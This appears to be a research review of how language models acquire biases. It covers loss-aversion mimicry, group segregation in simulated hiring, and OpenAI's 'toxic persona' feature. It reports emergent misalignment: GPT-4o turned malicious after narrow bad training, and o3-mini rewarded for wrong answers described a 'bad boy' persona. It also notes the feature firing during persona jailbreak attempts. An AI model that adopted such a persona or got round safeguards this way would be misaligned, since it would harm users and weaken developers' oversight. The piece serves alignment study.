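*Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026) tested whether reading about a bias makes a model show it. The bias was loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than an equal gain. GPT-4o and a Qwen model read the summary of one of three research reviews, then decided whether to accept a series of coin-toss bets. In the three reviews, people gave losses 1.96, 1.31 or 1.07 times as much weight as gains. GPT-4o also did the task after reading the full papers.

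Yechiam and Tarabeih gave language models research on loss aversion in the prompt. The models showed more loss aversion when the research reported more of it, even though the text described it as a bias. Yechiam and Tarabeih conclude that papers about biases can become self-fulfilling for language models. But the prompt told the models to use only the information provided, so they may just have been following instructions. Because the research was in the prompt, the experiment also shows imitation of a prompt rather than recall from training.

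In another experiment, the researchers did not tell the models to rely on a paper. They invented two currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas, and told the models that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. Anyone would prefer the larger amount, so this isn't evidence that people like one currency more than the other. The models still treated Tenits as the better currency. In a version where people did prefer one currency, the models copied the preference, but less strongly when acting on it meant accepting a much smaller sum.

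These were economic choices, not choices between groups. But if group bias works the same way, an agent could start to favour its own group after reading a neutral report that other people favour theirs, or even after seeing a pattern of choices unrelated to loyalty.

### New biases about invented groups

Models can also develop a bias that they could not have learned from text. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had models play a hiring consultant in a fictional city. In each of 40 rounds, the model saw a job and four applicants, one from each of four invented groups (Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki). It chose one applicant and learned whether that person had succeeded. Every applicant had a 90 per cent chance of success in every job, but the model wasn't told this.

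The jobs fell into four classes, which people associate with different levels of warmth and competence. Doctors, for example, count as high in both, and janitors as low in both. The researchers measured how far the model confined each group to certain classes:

$$SI = 2 - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{g} H(p_g), \qquad H(p_g) = -\sum_{j} p_{g,j}\log_2 p_{g,j}$$

Here $p_{g,j}$ is the share of group $g$'s jobs that are in class $j$. The entropy, $H$, is 2 if the group's jobs are spread evenly over the four classes and 0 if they are all in one class. The stratification index, $SI$, therefore runs from 0 for an even spread to 2 for complete segregation. It would be 1 if every group split its jobs evenly between two classes.

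Random hiring gave an index of 0.25, because about ten jobs per group rarely divide evenly. People who had played the same game scored 0.84. The leading models averaged 1.39, and OpenAI's o3 scored 1.83. Newer and larger models segregated the groups more than their predecessors did, although newer models usually do better on standard tests of stereotypes.

Wu and colleagues attribute the segregation to too little exploration, because a model that sees a Tufa doctor succeed tends to keep hiring Tufas for similar jobs. They tested this by cutting the chance of success to 10 per cent, which gave models more reason to try someone else. Segregation fell, and in two cases it dropped below the level of random hiring.

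Associations copied from the training data can't easily explain the result, because the groups were invented and ended up in different jobs from one run to the next. This variation averaged 0.52 for the models and 0.47 for people, where 0 would mean the same pattern every time. When Claude Sonnet 4 answered without reasoning first, it segregated the groups strongly (1.79), but its pattern varied much less between runs (0.30). The prompt always listed the groups in the same order, so this model may have had a fixed response to the names or their positions.

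Training text may still have contributed a more general assumption. The model had to treat a person's group as a useful guide to how well they would do a job, as human writing often does. The prompt also encouraged this by mentioning that jobs may need different skills and giving no information about the applicants except their ancestral village. In a similar task about placing refugees in cities, adding each person's age and education reduced segregation by ethnic group more than adding their hair colour and the shape of a tattoo did.

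This is stereotyping, but not intergroup bias as social psychologists define it, because the model belonged to none of the groups. Every applicant was equally likely to succeed, so a model that always hired Tufa doctors would score as many points on average as one that hired doctors from every group. Most models hired very evenly once the researchers added a bonus that shrank each time the model chose the same group for the same class of job. Asking the model to be fair helped much less. Cleaner training text would probably not have helped as much as the bonus, since the bias came from what happened during the game.

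### Hateful characters in the training text

A model that plays a bigot convincingly must have learned somewhere how bigots talk. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found evidence of the source while studying a different problem in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. When they trained GPT-4o to give wrong advice on a narrow subject, it became malicious on other subjects too. For instance, after training on bad advice about car maintenance, it suggested robbing a bank when asked how to make money quickly.

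To find out what had changed, the researchers at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into separate features. They looked for features that became more active after the bad training. They then added each of the most promising ones to the activations of ordinary GPT-4o, and subtracted it from those of the malicious versions. One, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, had an especially strong effect. Adding it made the ordinary model malicious, and subtracting it made the malicious models behave better.

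OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) links this feature to the model's pretraining data. The researchers trained the autoencoder on the base model's activations, so the feature existed before GPT-4o became a chatbot. In a large amount of internet text, the passages that activated it most strongly were mainly quotations from morally questionable characters, including a Nazi airman joking about attacks on civilians, a scheming character in fan fiction and a man boasting about a system for seducing women.

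An experiment with o3-mini also suggests that the model could already play such a character. Wang and colleagues rewarded it for wrong answers instead of showing it examples of them. A reward is a single number and can't teach a model how a villain talks, yet the model became malicious in general. Its written reasoning sometimes described it as having a "bad boy" persona.

The link to specific passages is less certain, because a passage can activate a feature without having helped to create it. To show that quotations from bigots and villains produced the feature, researchers would have to train a model without them.

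The researchers also did not measure intergroup bias. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intention to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. A toxic character might treat every group equally badly, like the "nasty person" persona that insulted younger sisters and schoolchildren. An experiment could test this by adding the feature while a model divides points between its own group and another. If both groups lost equally, the feature would represent general malice.

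In the version of GPT-4o used in ChatGPT, the feature was most active when users tried to get around the safeguards by giving the model an abnormal persona. Persona prompts and harmful training may therefore bring out the same character. The hostility direction that Abdurahman and colleagues found in Mistral is weaker evidence about training text, because they obtained it by telling the model to be hostile. Subtracting it lowered average hostility only from 1.63 to 1.40 on their 5-point scale, since the model's responses were already mostly friendly.

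Hu's partisan tweets probably had a more ordinary effect, since a model trained on many angry tweets may just write more of them. Wang and colleagues found that training on natural human writing made a model malicious in general only if the model had also become slightly incoherent or was slightly misaligned beforehand.

### What later training changes

Developers usually rely on later training to make a model behave acceptably, and this training seems to work mainly by strengthening one character, the helpful assistant. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes a feature associated with giving advice and explanations, whose activity fell more than any other feature's in the malicious models. When the researchers strengthened it, the misalignment score dropped below 1 per cent.

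Very little training can be enough to turn a malicious model back into a normal assistant. One version of GPT-4o became malicious after learning to write insecure code, and its score for malicious behaviour returned to zero after 120 examples of secure code. This quick recovery suggests that the insecure code had changed which character the model played without erasing the assistant. Training a model to be polite probably doesn't erase its hateful characters either, so it may still be able to produce the hateful text that its developers trained it to avoid.

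In the sentence-completion tests of intergroup bias, instruction tuning reduced derogation but not favouritism, while training on people's preferences reduced both. The instruction-tuned BLOOMZ models showed no derogation at first, but all of them became more hostile to outgroups after Hu and colleagues trained them on partisan tweets, so instruction tuning had not made them resistant to later training on biased text.

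The apparent effect of training also depends on what is measured. Liu and colleagues found that instruction tuning in Chinese models often narrowed the gap in sentiment between sentences about "us" and "them", while gaps in toxicity were more persistent. The toxicity gaps were small to begin with, but a developer who checked only sentiment would have missed them.

#### Training a model to be neutral

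Prama and colleagues designed Ingroup-Outgroup Neutralization (ION) to reduce us-and-them bias. Models first write "We are" and "They are" sentences without a persona, as a conservative, and as a liberal. The researchers use these sentences and their bias scores to get moral judgements from a model, then have it rewrite the judgements to consider several perspectives. They train the model on the rewritten judgements.

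The last step is direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers. For a sentence $x$, let $y_w$ be the balanced judgement and $y_l$ the biased one. The loss is

$$L = -\ln \sigma\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)} - \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model's current probability of giving an answer, and $\pi_0$ is its probability before this step. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the training responds to a change. The loss falls when the balanced answer becomes more likely relative to the biased one, which can happen without the model losing the ability to write the biased answer.

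Prama and colleagues report that, in the best case, ION reduced the difference in sentiment between the two kinds of sentence by 69 per cent. A model trained to write balanced judgements may also become blander about everything, which would reduce the difference without changing how it treats groups.

Another problem is that GPT-4.1's bias scores helped to produce the training data, and GPT-4.1 was also the study's judge. If it wrongly scores a certain cautious style as neutral, training with ION could produce that style, and GPT-4.1 would then give it good scores. The sentiment figure may be less vulnerable to this problem than the judge's scores, but human ratings of the sentences before and after training would be better evidence than either.

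Another useful test would be to give the trained model a biased history in its prompt. A model trained with ION might be neutral by default and still copy the bias of the agents around it, as GPT-6 Astra did in Chen's experiments.
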